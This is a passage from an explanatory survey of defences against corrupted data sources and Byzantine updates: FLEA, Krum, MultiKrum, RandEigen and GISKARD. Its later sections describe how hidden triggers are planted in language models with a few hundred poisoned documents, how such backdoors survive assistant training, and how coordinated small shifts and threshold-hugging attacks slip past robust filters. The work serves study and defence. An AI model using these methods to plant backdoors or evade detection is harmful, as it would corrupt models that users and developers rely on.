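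On Adult, the worst manipulation leaves a model trained on the pooled data with a gap of 22 percentage points between men and women. FLEA reduces the gap to 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the oracle. On the smaller collections, FLEA falls short of the oracle by at most 1.7 points on either measure, which is less than the usual variation between runs. The pattern holds for three other fair training methods and for training that ignores fairness.

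The accuracies are modest. About 76 percent of the people in Adult earn at most $50,000, so a model that predicted this for everyone would beat the oracle on accuracy and be perfectly fair. The same is true of German credit, where 70 percent of the applicants are good risks. The comparison with the oracle measures how much damage the filter prevents, and a small gap doesn't mean the model is useful.

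Chance also limits what we can learn from the smallest collection, German credit, whose test set has 200 people, about 62 of them women. A perfectly fair model that approved 70 percent of applicants would still show an average gap of five to six points, about the same as the oracle's.

### Fifty-one regions

| Corrupted sources | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 74.4 / 93.4 | 73.7 / 87.0 | 72.9 / 80.1 | 71.2 / 73.4 | 58.2 / 73.9 |
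| Vote of separate models | 74.9 / 97.1 | 74.3 / 93.8 | 73.5 / 89.1 | 71.9 / 81.7 | 65.8 / 60.4 |
| FLEA | 75.4 / 99.4 | 75.4 / 99.5 | 75.4 / 99.5 | 75.3 / 99.4 | 74.0 / 94.2 |
| Oracle | 75.2 / 99.5 | 75.2 / 99.6 | 75.3 / 99.7 | 75.3 / 99.7 | 75.1 / 99.6 |

FLEA matches the oracle almost exactly with up to 20 corrupted sources. Its accuracy is sometimes slightly higher, which Iofinova and colleagues attribute to chance. With 25 corrupted sources, it loses about one point of accuracy and five points of fairness. The researchers suspect that the real differences between regions and the random errors in the distances are together too large for FLEA to choose sources perfectly.

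FLEA also has no room for error in that case, because it keeps 26 sources and exactly 26 are clean. Every clean source it drops is replaced by a corrupted one. With 20 corrupted sources, 31 are clean, so FLEA can drop five of them and still keep only clean sources.

### Voting instead of filtering

The vote in these tables is a simpler method that trains one model on each source and uses the majority prediction for each person. It needs no distances or threshold. It beats pooling on Adult and COMPAS, and on the census data when at most 20 sources are corrupted.

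The vote suffers because it still counts the corrupted models' answers. Suppose 25 of 51 models are corrupted and all give the same wrong answer about a person. The right answer then needs the votes of all 26 clean models, so it loses if even one of them makes a mistake. With 20 corrupted models, the right answer still wins if up to five clean models are wrong. Small sources make such mistakes more likely, since each model learns only from its own source. On German credit, each model has 160 records, and the vote is less fair than pooling.

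Iofinova and colleagues also tried two robust training methods designed for somewhat different problems. Each helped against some manipulations but failed badly against others. On the Adult dataset, the two methods' worst fairness scores were 15.4 and 50.7, both far below pooling.

### The threshold from theory

The majority filter had almost no effect with its theoretical threshold. Its results were identical to those of pooling on three of the four smaller collections, and differed by at most 0.1 points on the census data. This is expected where the threshold exceeds 1, the largest possible discrepancy.

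On Adult, the filter raised accuracy from 66.2 to 69.3 but left fairness at 77.6, possibly because of the size of its threshold. If each category in the Adult records becomes one yes-or-no measurement, there are a little over 40 measurements, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.56. Reversing every label can change a model's error by more than that. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on a clean source is right only 20 percent of the time on the reversed one, a difference of 0.6. Reversing the recorded gender changes only one measurement and affects most models' error far less, so the filter could remove some sources with false labels but probably kept those with false genders.

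### Which of the three distances matters?

FLEA adds up discrepancy, disparity and disbalance, which compare two sources by models' error, by models' unfairness and by the size of the groups. To see what each contributes, Iofinova and colleagues repeated the experiments with some of them switched off:

| Distances in use | Drugs | Census, 20 corrupted | Census, 25 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 64.4 / 93.0 | 75.3 / 99.5 | 74.0 / 94.2 |
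| Without discrepancy | 52.1 / 72.6 | 69.9 / 98.4 | 53.9 / 95.2 |
| Without disparity | 64.3 / 88.9 | 75.3 / 95.6 | 75.0 / 89.9 |
| Without disbalance | 64.3 / 92.5 | 75.3 / 99.5 | 74.1 / 94.5 |
| Discrepancy alone | 64.3 / 86.4 | 75.3 / 93.9 | 75.1 / 89.3 |
| None (random choice) | 52.9 / 70.5 | 64.8 / 74.9 | 56.5 / 72.6 |

Discrepancy matters most. Without it, the filter does no better on Drugs than picking sources at random, because discrepancy is the only one of the three that uses the labels. Leaving out disparity worsens fairness by about four points in each of these columns. Leaving out disbalance never changes a result by more than the variation between runs.

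Disbalance does help on Adult when disparity is left out. Discrepancy alone reaches a fairness of 89.2, and adding disbalance raises it to 98.2, the same as using all three. This is probably because women make up a third of the people in Adult, so reversing the genders raises their share to two thirds, which disbalance detects easily. In the census data women make up 52 percent, so reversing the genders hardly changes the group sizes, and only disparity is likely to detect it.

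With 25 corrupted regions, dropping disparity raises accuracy by one point but lowers fairness by more than four. Iofinova and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss from including disparity to its larger chance errors, which can make the filter remove a clean source.

### A linear filter for a non-linear model

Iofinova and colleagues also tested FLEA's linear filter with boosted decision trees as the final model. On the Adult dataset, this gave 77.9 percent accuracy and a fairness score of 92.1. The oracle scored 78.5 and 93.3, and pooling scored 66.2 and 86.9. The theoretical threshold also worked here, with 77.5 percent accuracy and a fairness score of 90.9.

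The gaps are wider on the small collections. On German credit, FLEA reached 64.5 and 84.4, while the oracle reached 69.0 and 92.8. Both learners train on three sources of the same size, so a gap this large probably comes from corrupted sources that the filter failed to remove. It isn't clear from the experiment whether the filter missed them because it was linear or because 160 records are too few to measure the distances well.

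Each setting took about 500 times as long with tree models as with linear models, mostly because of the search for good hyperparameters, and Iofinova and colleagues tested only some of the combinations.

### Why there is no detection rate

Iofinova and colleagues decline to report what share of the corrupted sources FLEA catches because they don't know which sources are harmful. They know which ones they manipulated, but whether a manipulation does harm also depends on the data and the learner. For example, if an adversary only changes the order of a source's records, a filter that keeps the source has made no mistake. Counting such sources as misses would understate how well the filter works.

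The argument is sound for a single overall figure but weaker for individual manipulations that clearly do harm. For instance, the share of sources with fully reversed labels that FLEA kept would help explain the losses with 25 corrupted regions.

### What the tests leave out

None of the eleven manipulations was designed to get past the filter. Most change a large share of the records in each source, which makes the source easier to detect. An adversary who knows the method could alter only as many records as the cut-off allows. FLEA's guarantee covers such an adversary, but only for sources much larger than most in the experiments, so the evidence at the sizes tested is limited to the eleven manipulations.

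The experiments also use only tables with a moderate number of columns, and no images, text or neural networks. With 51 sources, FLEA trains 2,550 classifiers, which would be infeasible if each were a large language model. A learner would then have to measure the distances with a much smaller model, as in the test with trees, and give up the guarantee.

### Newer tests

There seems to be no independent replication of the FLEA experiments, but a similar rule has been tested on medical data. In *Robust Inference for Federated Meta-Learning* (2023; journal version 2025), Guo, Li and colleagues compare every pair of sites with a statistical test and keep each site that agrees with more than half of all sites, counting itself. The sites exchange only summary statistics, so patient records stay at each site.

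In one experiment, Guo and colleagues simulated ten sites that each estimated a treatment's effect from 1,000 patients. The true effect was −1 at six sites, −1.1 at two and −1.2 at two. They computed a 95 percent confidence interval from the sites that remained after the vote. The interval contained the majority's effect of −1 in only 27.4 percent of 500 runs. With a stricter rule, which keeps the largest group of sites that all agree with each other, it did so in 43.2 percent.

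The outlying sites pass the vote because they are so close to the rest. A single site's estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is too large to reveal a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 reliably. If the vote keeps all ten sites, their average effect is −1.06, which is off by 0.06, but the interval extends only about 0.04 to either side. That error may not matter to someone who just needs a good estimate, but the interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Guo and colleagues correct this by repeating the selection many times with random changes to the measured differences and combining the resulting intervals. In their simulations, the combined interval reached the intended 95 percent coverage.

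They also applied the method to 42,655 patients hospitalised with COVID-19, using data from 16 healthcare centres that represent 275 hospitals in four countries. Most centres agreed on how each of 15 risk factors affects mortality. One centre differed from the rest on the risk for patients aged 18 to 25, and another on the risk for those over 80. Each belonged to the majority in only about 2 percent of the repeated selections for that factor, yet the stricter rule, applied once, had kept both. Nobody knows whether these two centres had faulty data or different patients.

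A test on images comes from Zhang, Wang and Tian (2026), in *ALIVE*. In their setting the sources all label the same items, so the learner can compare labels directly. It excludes a source once there is strong statistical evidence that the source disagrees with the majority label too often. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small images, they mixed three clean sources with one or two that had a fixed share of wrong labels:

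| Wrong labels | Corrupted sources | Runs in which the rule excluded them | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 of 4 | 0 of 40 | −0.14 |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 40 of 40 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 2 of 5 | 40 of 40 | +0.62 |
| 80% | 1 of 4 | 40 of 40 | +0.55 |

The rule never excluded a clean source in these runs. By design, it also kept the source with 20 percent wrong labels, because with four sources it tolerates disagreement of up to 25 percent. The last column compares the full method with the same training without any checks. At 40 percent wrong labels, the rule found the corrupted source every time, but accuracy still fell slightly because the checks used up part of a fixed budget.

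Zhang and colleagues then tried the rule on real answers from 39 crowd workers to the same 108 yes-or-no questions. Sixteen workers disagreed with the majority more than the rule allows. The cautious bound from theory excluded none of them in 10,000 replays with the questions in random order. Without the bound, the rule excluded all sixteen, but in every replay it also excluded at least one of the other 23. A sharper bound avoided both errors, though it typically needed answers to 95 of the 108 questions. The majority's answer was right only 76 percent of the time, so a worker who disagreed with it could well have been correct.

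## Can the same rule be applied to model updates instead of data?

The majority filter needs access to the data, but sources can't always share it. For example, privacy rules may forbid hospitals from handing over patient records. In federated learning, participants train one shared model while keeping their data to themselves. A server sends the model's current parameters to every hospital. Each hospital computes a gradient on its own records and sends it back. The gradient has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The server averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction and starts the next round. What a participant sends back, whether a gradient or some other change to the parameters, is called its update.

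Keeping the records with their sources doesn't make them fully private. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can use updates to reconstruct training examples or to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. But the server has no records on which to measure discrepancy, so it can only compare the updates.

Averaging updates is riskier than pooling data. In a pooled dataset, a corrupted hospital counts only for its share of the records, while an update can be as large as its sender likes. If there are n participants and the others' updates add up to S, a corrupted hospital can make the average equal any U it wants by sending nU − S. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no fixed weighting of the updates withstands even one corrupted participant. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine"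 participant is one that may behave in any way.) The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes of such behavior, along with deliberate attacks.

The majority rule can also be applied to model updates, because its proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. However, the server would need a new threshold in every round, because the spread of the clean gradients changes as the model changes.

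### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues avoid a threshold by ranking the updates. Their rule, Krum, needs to know f, the largest number of updates that may be corrupted, and requires n > 2f + 2. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Compute the squared Euclidean distance between every two updates.
2. Give each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
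3. Use the update with the lowest score and ignore the rest.

Suppose seven hospitals train a model with a single parameter, and F and G are corrupted. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score adds up three squared distances:

| Hospital | Update | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.11 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
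| D | 1.4 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.17 |
| E | 1.6 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.25 | 0.45 |
| F | 3.0 | 1.96, 2.56, 3.24 | 7.76 |
| G | 11.7 | 75.69, 102.01, 106.09 | 283.79 |

Krum uses C's update of 1.2. The clean updates average 1.26, and all seven together average 3.0.

F's update equals the overall average, so the server would choose it under a simpler rule that picked the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. F's sum is 91.06, while E's is 104.78. G's only role is to pull the average towards F with an extreme value. Blanchard and colleagues give this attack as the reason for counting only near neighbours. Examining every group of n − f updates and choosing the most compact one would be safer, but with 10 corrupted updates out of 100 there are about 17 trillion such groups.

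MultiKrum averages the q updates with the lowest scores instead of using only one. With q = n − f = 5, it averages the updates of A to E and gets 1.26, which equals the clean average.

The reasoning behind Krum resembles the proof for the majority filter. Krum selects a corrupted update only if its score is no higher than that of every clean update. A corrupted update has more neighbours than there are other corrupted updates, so some of its neighbours are clean, and it must lie close to them to get a low score. Each update also has f + 1 others that are not its neighbours, and at least one of these is clean, so every neighbour is at least as close as that clean update. Corrupted neighbours therefore can't raise a clean update's score much.

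Krum needs more than the five hospitals in the earlier examples, where two are corrupted. Each score would depend on a single neighbour, so the corrupted hospitals, D and E, could send identical updates that score zero, and Krum would select one of them. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) fixes this by counting n − f − 1 neighbours, which works whenever fewer than half of the updates are corrupted. For five hospitals, that is two neighbours, the same number the majority filter requires.

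### How Krum differs from filtering datasets

| | Majority filter | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Largest difference in any model's error | Euclidean distance between updates |
| Time of decision | Once, before training | In every round |
| What the learner must set | The threshold θ | The number f |
| Result | All sources with enough neighbours | One update, or q with MultiKrum |
| Work per comparison | Training a classifier | Subtracting two lists of numbers |

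Both methods compare every pair of hospitals. Krum's comparisons take much less computation, but the server repeats them in every round. This means a clean hospital whose update isn't selected in one round can still contribute in the next. It also means a corrupted hospital can behave well for fifty rounds before attacking, or adjust its updates based on how the model responds.

If the number of corrupted updates, f, is unknown, the server can set it to the highest value that Krum allows, because a guarantee for f corrupted updates also holds for fewer. MultiKrum then averages fewer clean updates, however, much as FLEA drops some clean sources as a precaution.

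The two methods also need different assumptions about the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The majority filter's guarantee holds for any hypothesis class whose estimation error shrinks with more data, but it doesn't specify how to find the best model. Krum's guarantee covers an actual training procedure, but it requires the loss to be smooth and its gradient to point roughly outwards far from the origin. The loss doesn't have to be convex, so it can have valleys other than the lowest.

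### The effect of dimension

Let d now stand for the number of parameters, and let σ be the typical chance error of a clean gradient in each of them. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output lies, on average, within η√d · σ of the true gradient, where

η² = 2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)).

The result is useful only if this distance is smaller than the length of the true gradient. For the seven hospitals, η is about 7.3 and the clean updates have a spread of about 0.24, so the bound is 1.8. The gradient's length is only about 1.26, so the theorem guarantees nothing here, although Krum missed the clean average by only 0.06.

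The factor √d makes large models harder to protect. With σ = 0.01, the chance error of a clean gradient has a length of about 1 for 10,000 parameters and 10 for a million. A corrupted update can put an error of that length into one harmful direction and still look like chance variation. Computing each gradient on more examples reduces σ, but only by the square root of their number, so a model with a hundred times as many parameters needs a hundred times as many examples per update for the same bound.

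Discrepancy also loses precision with richer classes of models, but it ignores differences that don't affect any model's error. Euclidean distance weights all parameters equally, including those that barely affect any prediction.

Noise also limits how far training can get. As the model improves, the true gradient gets shorter, but the random errors may not shrink with it. Krum therefore brings the model to a region where the gradient is no longer than about η√d · σ, and once it is there, corrupted participants may be able to steer it.

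### Error rates

Konstantinov and colleagues compare their filter with two methods that Yin and colleagues and Alistarh and colleagues published in 2018 for training with corrupted updates. With k clean sources of m examples each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates are

dataset filtering: 1/√(km) + α/√m

robust gradient methods: 1/√(km) + α/√m + 1/m.

The extra term is usually small. For ten hospitals with 2,500 records each, two of them corrupted, the three terms are 0.007, 0.004 and 0.0004. The extra term matters when many participants each hold little data and there is little corruption. With 10,000 phones holding 100 examples each, all of them clean, the first term is 0.001 and the extra term is 0.01. Yin and colleagues can remove the extra term if the server knows an upper limit on α in advance.

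Konstantinov and colleagues warn against making too much of the similarity, because the guarantees of the gradient methods require assumptions such as a convex, smooth loss. The second rate also doesn't apply to Krum, which uses only one participant's gradient in each round.

### What the 2026 analysis of MultiKrum proves

Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum to Krum, but the theory lagged behind its use. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a version that recomputes the scores after each selection, but left open the faster version, which computes them once. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) analyse the faster version, with n − f − 1 neighbours per update. They call their result the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had already proved a bound for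 nearly the same rule under an earlier definition of robustness.

Their measure, the robustness coefficient κ*, is based on a ratio computed for a given set of updates. The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's output and the clean average, and the denominator is the average squared distance of the clean updates from that average. In the seven-hospital example, this ratio is about 0.08 for Krum, 0 for MultiKrum with q = 5, and 65 for plain averaging. The coefficient κ* is the largest value the ratio can take over all sets of updates and all choices of which n − f updates are clean. For plain averaging, it is infinite if even one update may be corrupted.

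Under the earlier definition, a rule was robust with constant κ if the ratio never exceeded κ. Any larger constant also met the definition, so two rules' constants could not be compared fairly. Bareilles and colleagues call κ* optimal because it is the smallest constant that works. They call it "an" optimal notion rather than "the" optimal one because a user may want more from a rule than closeness to the clean average.

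They don't calculate κ* exactly but prove limits on both sides. For 100 updates, 10 of them corrupted, their formulas give:

| | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | – |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum with q = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

MultiKrum's output is at most 1.6 times as far from the clean average as a typical clean update is, compared with 2.6 times for Krum. The 2017 formula gives a factor of about 21 for Krum, but it measures the distance to the true gradient rather than the clean average. In this case, MultiKrum's upper limit is lower than Krum's only if it averages at least 39 of the 100 updates.

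The ranges in the table overlap, so they don't prove that MultiKrum's κ* is lower than Krum's. The upper limit is also loose when corruption is rare. With f = 0 and q = n, MultiKrum just averages clean updates, so its κ* is 0, but the formula gives 1. Although d doesn't appear in κ*, dimension still matters because the typical distance that κ* multiplies grows with √d.

### Faster and stronger rules

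Other rules limit the error relative to the largest spread of the clean updates in any single direction, which need not grow with d. Until recently, these rules were too slow for large models because their running times grew at least with the square of the number of parameters. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* introduces RandEigen, the method mentioned earlier that removes outlying updates step by step. It saves time by randomly compressing each update to one or two thousand numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. It then looks for outliers along the direction in which the compressed updates vary most.

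The proved error limit doesn't depend on d, but its constant is large. With 5 percent of the updates corrupted, the limit is about 190 times the largest spread in any direction. The limit rises as corruption becomes rarer, which suggests that it is far from tight. The proof covers corrupted fractions up to one twelfth.

The experiments went further, with a fifth of the participants corrupted. The hardest attack, HiDRA, targets filters that have a fixed threshold by placing corrupted updates just below it. The next table shows test accuracy in percent for two image collections and for a language model, BERT, that judges the sentiment of sentences:

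| | Plain average | Two older filters | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no attack | 94.5 | 93.0 and 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Handwritten digits, HiDRA | 10.0 | 9.8 and 10.0 | 93.4 |
| Clothing images, HiDRA | 8.8 | 10.1 and 10.5 | 76.8 |
| BERT, no attack | 94.5 | 92.9 and 93.7 | 92.5 |
| BERT, HiDRA | 44.8 | 43.7 and 47.1 | 92.7 |

RandEigen took about 2 seconds per round, while the older filters took between 31 and 42 seconds. The older filters have strong theoretical guarantees, but their implementations lose them by splitting each update into blocks of 1,000 parameters to save time. RandEigen has no fixed threshold for HiDRA to exploit. The researchers add that limiting the error in each round may not stop an attack whose small effects build up over many rounds.

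Robust rules are harder to apply when individual updates must also be hidden, because the rules have to compare those updates. Touat and colleagues rule out Krum because comparing and ranking encrypted updates takes too much computation. Their system, GISKARD, instead approximates the median of each parameter. Every participant reports whether its value is at most some number p, the system counts the answers in encrypted form, and the process repeats with a higher or lower p. A corrupted participant can change each count by at most one, however extreme its value is.

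With 25 of 100 participants corrupted and nearly identical data distributions, models trained with this median reached at least 97 percent accuracy on handwritten digits under two strong attacks. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, models trained with the median reached only 57 percent under one of the attacks. A filter called CAF, which also looks for directions of unusual variation, reached 70 percent. All the rules did worse when the clean participants' data differed strongly.

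The privacy requires a lot of communication. Touat and colleagues estimate that with a million participants, a tenth of them corrupted, the busiest participant would send and receive about 2 terabytes to find the median of a single parameter, and a practical model has thousands of parameters or more.

### Are false updates worse than false data?

Under certain conditions, a participant who can only falsify its records, and must then compute its updates correctly, can do as much harm as one who can send any update. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*.

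The theorem applies to personalised federated learning, in which each participant also trains its own model, and a penalty keeps these models close to the shared one. It requires convex losses and a constant step size. It also requires that a participant with enough data can bring its own model arbitrarily close to any model it prefers, whatever the others send. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition. Under these requirements, an attacker can use converging updates to drive the shared model to a chosen target if and only if some false dataset can bring the shared model arbitrarily close to that target.

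The harder half of the proof shows how to turn false updates into false data. Once the attacker's updates have settled, their pull on the shared model is constant, and some fixed personal model would exert nearly the same pull. The attacker invents records and labels them with that personal model. Honest training on enough of these records recovers the personal model, and the shared model ends up near the target.

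In one experiment, a single attacker tried to make a shared model classify every handwritten 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Ten honest participants had 6,000 images each, but the attacker succeeded with only 2,000 invented ones. The attack worked because the penalty was the squared distance between models, so a participant's influence grew without limit as its model moved away. Using the plain distance instead caps each participant's influence, and the corresponding attack with false updates failed under this penalty.

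The equivalence concerns a training method that doesn't remove outliers, and it holds when the attacker can supply as many records as it needs. In the majority filter's setting, a corrupted source supplies m records and has to pass a comparison with the other sources. The equivalence therefore doesn't mean that Krum and the majority filter offer equal protection. The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that never converge, such as those that keep the shared model moving back and forth.

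The theorem also generally doesn't cover deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so the attacker's data can't determine a single set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues can apply their theory when only the last layer is being trained and the attacker can generate inputs that produce any desired values in the layer before it.

Where the equivalence holds, an attack is harder to expose, because a participant that falsified its records can show the server its whole dataset and prove that it computed every update correctly.

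## How much harm can a manipulation do if it looks like clean data?

The majority filter keeps an altered dataset if it lies close enough to the clean ones. The best defence of the method is that such a dataset can do little damage. If a corrupted file has a discrepancy of 0.02 from a clean one, any model's error rates on the two files differ by at most two percentage points. The filter detects changes large enough to have much effect on average error.

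Iofinova and colleagues call a manipulation benign if the altered file stays close to clean data in discrepancy, disparity and disbalance, and malignant if at least one of these distances is large.

No filter can detect every alteration. If an intruder replaced hospital E's file with the records of 1,000 other patients from the same population, the new file would follow the same distribution as the old one, and no test of the records could reveal the swap. Missing it doesn't harm training, since the new file is just as good.

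### One altered record in a hundred

A short calculation shows how much an intruder can change without moving a file far. Suppose the intruder alters a share ε of the m examples in source i. Each example adds either 0 or 1/m to a model's error on the file, and only εm examples have changed. For every model h, the errors before and after the change therefore satisfy

|R̂ᵢ′(h) − R̂ᵢ(h)| ≤ εm · (1/m) = ε.

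The altered file is thus within ε of the original. By the triangle inequality, its discrepancy to any other dataset j can have changed by at most ε:

|d(i′, j) − d(i, j)| ≤ ε.

This holds for every hypothesis class and for anything the intruder writes into the altered records.

If the intruder alters 10 of a hospital's 1,000 records, ε is 0.01. The clean hospitals lie 0.03 to 0.05 apart, so the altered file lies at most 0.06 from the others and stays under the threshold of 0.10. The theoretical threshold is much looser, at about 0.30 even for sources with 7,814 records. FLEA has no fixed threshold, but a 0.01 increase in distance is smaller than the variation among the clean hospitals' distances. Larger sources would allow a stricter threshold, but the intruder could then alter only one record in a thousand.

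The effect on average error is small too. If hospitals D and E each have 1 percent of their records altered, 0.4 percent of the merged data is altered. In general, the error of any model on the merged data changes by at most αε, which adds at most 2αε to the excess risk, or 0.008 in this example. This is well below the general bound of 3s(m) per corrupted source, but a small group can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small.

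Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of average damage in language models. They corrupted different shares of the training text and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, so it shrinks towards zero as the share does. They did not measure hidden triggers, which behave differently.

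### Hidden triggers

The filter's guarantee concerns a model's expected error on new examples from the distribution D. An input that almost never occurs under D adds almost nothing to this error, whatever the model does with it. An attacker can exploit this with a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. The trigger is a feature that ordinary inputs lack, such as an odd phrase in a text or a small patch in an image, and it makes the model behave as the attacker chose. A model with a trigger can have the same expected error as one without, so the filter's guarantee still holds even if the learned model has one.

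The clean majority can't correct the trigger either. Larger hospitals would have helped with the very rare patient in the earlier example, but more clean data wouldn't help here because none of it contains the feature the attacker invented.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many altered examples a trigger needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on training sets of 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each set also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that trained the model to write gibberish after a certain phrase.

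With 250 documents, but not with 100, the trigger worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. If they had all come from one source that supplied 1 percent of the text, that source's ε would have been 0.016 percent. Its discrepancy to any other source, measured in errors per token, could then have changed by at most ε, or 0.00016.

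This finding reverses the usual advantage of large sources. If a trigger always takes 250 examples, ε = 250/m, while the chance differences between clean sources shrink only as 1/√m. In a source of 10,000 examples, the alteration could change the discrepancy by 0.025, while chance differences are about 0.01. In a source of a million, the figures are 0.00025 and 0.001, so the alteration is too small to distinguish from chance. The alteration and the chance differences are equal in size at 62,500 examples.

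The required number depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the hidden behaviour was an unwanted use of a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples implanted the trigger reliably, and neither did 750 examples when they made up 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. A source of 1,000 examples would have to be almost entirely poisoned to supply enough, which would make it much easier to detect.

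Clean data can even make a trigger more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it with a false label. The network classified only 9.8 percent of these patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 percent. Without the patch, the network classified at most 0.3 percent of the test digits as 7.

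Clarke and colleagues explain this by the ambiguity of the poisoned examples. The patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can attribute the label 7 to either the patch or the digit. Clean images of the same digits rule out the digit as the cause. The majority filter may supply these images when it merges a corrupted source with clean ones. A learner who first trained a test model on the suspicious source alone could miss the problem. Testing that model on patched digits from 0 to 4 would have revealed it, however, because the network almost always classified those as 7 with or without the clean images.

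Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger, but they didn't test whether triggers survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this on a model with 4 billion parameters after poisoning 0.1 percent of its original training data. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked. The success rate was 0.2 percent after the original training, but 22.5, 24.2 and 20.0 percent after the three later stages. In this single training run, the later training did not remove the effect.

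Poisoned text also doesn't have to come from a corrupted source. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted through public comment forms could reach about 0.13 percent of the documents in Common Crawl, a large web archive used for training. If each website counts as a source, an attacker could make very small changes to many sources. Nearly all of them would pass the filter, even though the assumption that most sources are untouched could be false.

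### Small shifts in the same direction

Corrupted participants can also do harm without a trigger if they all make the same small change, as researchers demonstrated with model updates in 2019. Robust rules for combining updates limit the error only relative to the spread of the honest updates, which is explicit in the definition Touat and colleagues use. An attacker can therefore do harm while staying within that spread.

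Suppose 100 participants train a model with one parameter, and 20 of them are corrupted. The honest updates vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ, and each corrupted participant sends an update about one σ above that average. About 16 percent of honest updates typically lie higher than that, so none of the corrupted ones looks unusual. But together they move the average of all 100 updates by about 0.2σ, while the chance error in the average of the 80 honest updates alone is only about 0.11σ.

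Using the median instead makes this attack more harmful. If the honest updates follow a normal distribution, the median moves by about 0.32σ. A median limits the influence of extreme values, but the attacker's values aren't extreme, and they all lie on the same side.

As with the hospitals that each reported a few cases too many, adding participants doesn't reduce the shift. The shift adds up over repeated rounds because it always points the same way, while honest errors partly cancel. If the spread stays the same for 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 20σ, while chance errors typically add up to 1.1σ.

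The majority filter compares datasets only once, so an attacker can't build up an effect this way. However, several corrupted datasets can still be skewed in the same direction without exceeding the threshold.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Some harmful data has no visible fault. In subliminal learning, a student language model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on text the teacher wrote about something else. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had removed every output that referred to the trait.

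Gisler and colleagues tried the same with ordinary sentences. Their teacher model preferred a certain animal and paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded those that scored too low. The student's preference was 19.1 percentage points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles than that of a student trained by a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted the animal, the differences were 18.1 and 12.8 points. For three other animals, the effect was weak or unclear.

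Comparing datasets misses such a trait for the same reason it misses a trigger. If the task is paraphrasing, discrepancy measures how well models paraphrase, but the trait appears in answers to questions about animals. A source can be as good as a clean one for the intended task and still change what the model does on other tasks.

In an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a teacher model that always spoke German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

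They illustrate the effect with a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that reaches the student is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

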